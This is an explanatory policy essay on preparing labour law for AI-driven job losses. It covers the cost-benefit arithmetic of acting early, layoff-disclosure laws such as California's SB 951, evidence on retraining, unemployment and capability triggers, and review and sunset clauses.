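A very early arrival date can weaken the case for slow preparations. Suppose general AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, but a new benefit system would be so incomplete by then that it would avoid only 5% of the loss. The expected saving is 0.5 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is less than the cost. Job losses would probably lag behind the technology, so the system might have longer to mature than this example assumes. Even so, anyone who expects general AI next year should favour measures that work within months, such as emergency payments through existing systems. Slow projects are most worthwhile when general AI is likely to arrive after they are ready, but not decades after.

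Measures that pay either way need a much lower chance of arrival. If preparation brings a benefit *B* even without general AI, the condition becomes

p × L × e + B > C

With *B* at 0.6, the break-even chance falls from 20% to 8%, so even the forecast 10% chance of full automation by 2037 would justify acting. If *B* is larger than *C*, acting is justified whatever the arrival date.

Legislators can also prepare later, so they are often choosing between starting this year and starting next year. At 5% interest, delaying a cost of 1 by a year saves 0.05. The delay does harm only if general AI arrives in the year when the later programme isn't ready and the earlier one would have been. If being ready would save 5, starting now is justified when the chance of arrival in that year is at least 1%. The panel's 20% by 2039 averages about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is above that threshold.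 But if a year of extra knowledge would also prevent a tenth of the money from being wasted, waiting would save 0.15 and the threshold would rise to 3%, so it would be better to wait. Waiting therefore makes more sense for expensive measures that are hard to design than for simple ones.

### Which measures depend on the date?

| Measure | Dependence on the date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
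| Bias audits, notice to applicants, appeals | None | In force in some places, delayed in others |
| Human check on automated dismissals (California) | None | Signed in September |
| AI disclosure in layoff notices (California) | Some | Signed; starts July 2027 |
| AI disclosure in layoff notices (Connecticut) | Some | In force since October |
| National reporting of AI-related layoffs | Some | Bills in both houses of Congress |
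| Consultation before employers introduce AI | Some | In force in parts of Europe |
| Retraining paid for by AI companies | Some | Senate bill, September |
| Longer unemployment benefits in a downturn | Some | Senate bill, October |
| Tax on data centres to fund help for workers | Much | Draft Senate text, October |
| Permanent income for people AI has displaced | Much | Not part of the Kelly or Wyden bills |

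The case for audits and appeals doesn't depend on when general AI arrives, because they deal with decisions that software already makes. Consultation is useful now too, but it would matter more if employers were about to reorganise whole departments around AI.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on when AI arrives, because retraining takes time to pay off. If a course costs a worker $20,000 in fees and lost pay, and then raises their earnings by $5,000 a year, it breaks even after four years. If AI takes over the new job after three years, the worker would have been better off without the course. If AI is expected to take over desk work soon, short courses or training for jobs that include manual work therefore make more sense.

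Permanent income support depends on the date mainly because it could cost so much. At $800 a week, supporting a million people for a year costs about $42 billion, and supporting ten million costs about $416 billion. Governments would need new revenue to cover the larger amount, but taxing companies for job losses would be hard to justify if the losses never came. A data centre tax might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as removing tax breaks the industry doesn't need.

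The federal bills are a long way from becoming law. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* found that many recent proposals focus on training. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced one of them, which would create a federal trust fund, funded by AI companies, for workers, jobseekers and communities. The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

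### What layoff notices can and can't reveal

California's SB 951 adds disclosures about AI to the state's existing warnings of mass layoffs. It applies when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses by replacing or automating the work. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the 60-day notice period, the size thresholds and the penalties unchanged. Workers will learn more about why they are losing their jobs, but won't get more time to find new ones. Policymakers may benefit most, because the state must publish a quarterly summary of the job losses.

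New York's experience suggests that employers may disclose very little. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no company cited AI in a layoff notice in the year after the state began asking. An earlier count had found only one that did, Nespresso. Yet according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers across the country had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts by the end of November. New York has roughly 6% of US jobs, so its proportionate share would be about 8,500. Many cuts are too small to require a notice, and companies may exaggerate AI's role in public, but the two sources are probably not both accurate.

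The wording of California's law could produce the same result. An insurer that dismisses 100 claims handlers after buying an AI system can usually also cite a lost contract or a reorganisation and argue that AI wasn't the substantial cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer Giella interviewed, says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

Even honest notices would miss slower hiring, which is where AI's effect on jobs seems most likely to appear first. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Supporters were still pressing the governor to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information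 Act*, 2026) and early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). Managers filling in these reports would still have to guess how many people their firm would have hired without AI. Asking every firm for its number of new recruits by age and occupation would be more reliable.

The older federal notice law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, also shows the limits of disclosure. It requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The GAO found that in 2001 employers gave notice in only about a third of the cases the law seemed to cover. Workers have to sue to enforce it, and the usual award is limited to back pay and benefits for the days of notice they didn't get.

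### Has retraining worked before?

The closest American precedent for AI retraining is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for courses and extended benefits for people who lost jobs because of foreign competition. A government-funded Mathematica evaluation published in 2012 found that participants earned less over the following four years than similar workers who hadn't taken part, partly because they were studying instead of working. They still hadn't caught up by the fourth year.

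*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) reached a more favourable conclusion by a better method. Some of the officials who decided which groups of workers qualified for help were stricter than others, so whether a borderline group got help depended partly on who handled its case, much as in a random trial. Workers whose groups qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

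If training pays off over about ten years, its value depends heavily on when general AI arrives. A worker who finished a course in 2027 would get most of the gain if general AI came in 2040, but might get very little if it came in 2030. Both studies also looked at an economy where other employers still needed people. They provide some support for helping workers whose industry shrinks, but almost none for relying mainly on retraining when AI can learn the new jobs too.

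### How a trigger works

A trigger is a rule that puts a measure into effect when some indicator crosses a threshold. Legislators can agree on it while they still disagree about forecasts, because someone who thinks mass unemployment will never come should expect the measure never to cost anything. A complete trigger needs:

1. An indicator that an independent body measures regularly.
2. A threshold, and how long the indicator must stay above it.
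3. An action that officials already have the money and systems to carry out.
4. A rule for switching the measure off.

Under Wyden's bill, for example, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks under the current standard (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

That threshold could trigger action on AI too late. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so if unemployment started at 4.5%, another 6.8 million people would have to become unemployed before the national rate reached 8.5%. That is nearly ten times the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. AI could devastate several professions without bringing the rate close to 8.5%. The rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work.

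An unemployment trigger could also be set off by something other than AI. National unemployment passed 8.5% in 1975, the early 1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020. This hardly matters for benefits, because people need help in any deep recession. It would matter for a tax on AI companies, which could take effect because of a banking crisis. That tax would need a more specific trigger, such as falling employment in many office occupations while output in the same industries kept growing.

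Support that switches on automatically can also switch off too early. The federal extended benefits programme generally requires a state's unemployment rate to be above a fixed level and higher than in the previous two or three years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer exceeded its earlier level. Many states therefore lost the extra weeks of benefits in 2012, while jobs were still scarce. AI could cause the same problem if it reduced employment slowly and permanently.

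### Should AI's abilities be the trigger?

A trigger based on what AI can do would give more warning than one based on unemployment. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners would need to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The second of these shows how hard it is to define a threshold. Claude writes well over half of the code Anthropic merges, while OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of the few-hour research tasks that staff give them. Neither figure measures the share of all AI research that AI does, and the companies that would have to supply a better figure have a strong interest in what it shows.

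Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires". They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. They would use indicators of AI's abilities to decide when to reassess, and observed economic effects to decide when to expand help for workers. They also warn that relying on economic effects assumes disruption will take years. If AI displaced people very suddenly, a government that waited for the statistics would be too late unless it had already built the systems to respond.

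Automatic action therefore seems best for benefits, which do little harm if they start unnecessarily. For taxes or restrictions on AI, it would be safer for an indicator to force a public review and a vote by a fixed date. The legislature could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to do so openly.

### Review clauses

A review clause requires someone to check a rule at set times. For example, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the law's list of high-risk uses. A sunset clause is stricter because it ends the rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.

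Companies can also carry out reviews themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test*, by Michael Santoro and Brewer Stone, proposes that employers assess an AI system's effect on workers before introducing it, after six months and then every year. They would measure things like error rates for different groups, swings in scheduled hours and the pace of work, and they would publish summaries. If an employer had no proper assessment, a court would presume a disputed dismissal or pay decision was unlawful unless the employer could show otherwise.

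That presumption is the most useful part of the proposal because it gives employers a reason to assess their systems even when no inspector visits. The annual timetable is weaker because AI companies now release new models every few months, so an employer could assess a system in January and be running a very different one by March. A major change of model, or a new use for the old one, should require a new assessment even if the annual one isn't due.

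Reviews also fail when the reviewer lacks money, access or independence. New York City's agency missed most of the possible bias-audit violations that state auditors later found, and it might have missed them every year if it had conducted yearly reviews. Sunset clauses carry a different risk, because a protection can lapse if a divided legislature fails to renew it. They suit experimental reporting rules better than basic rights, such as the right to challenge a dismissal.
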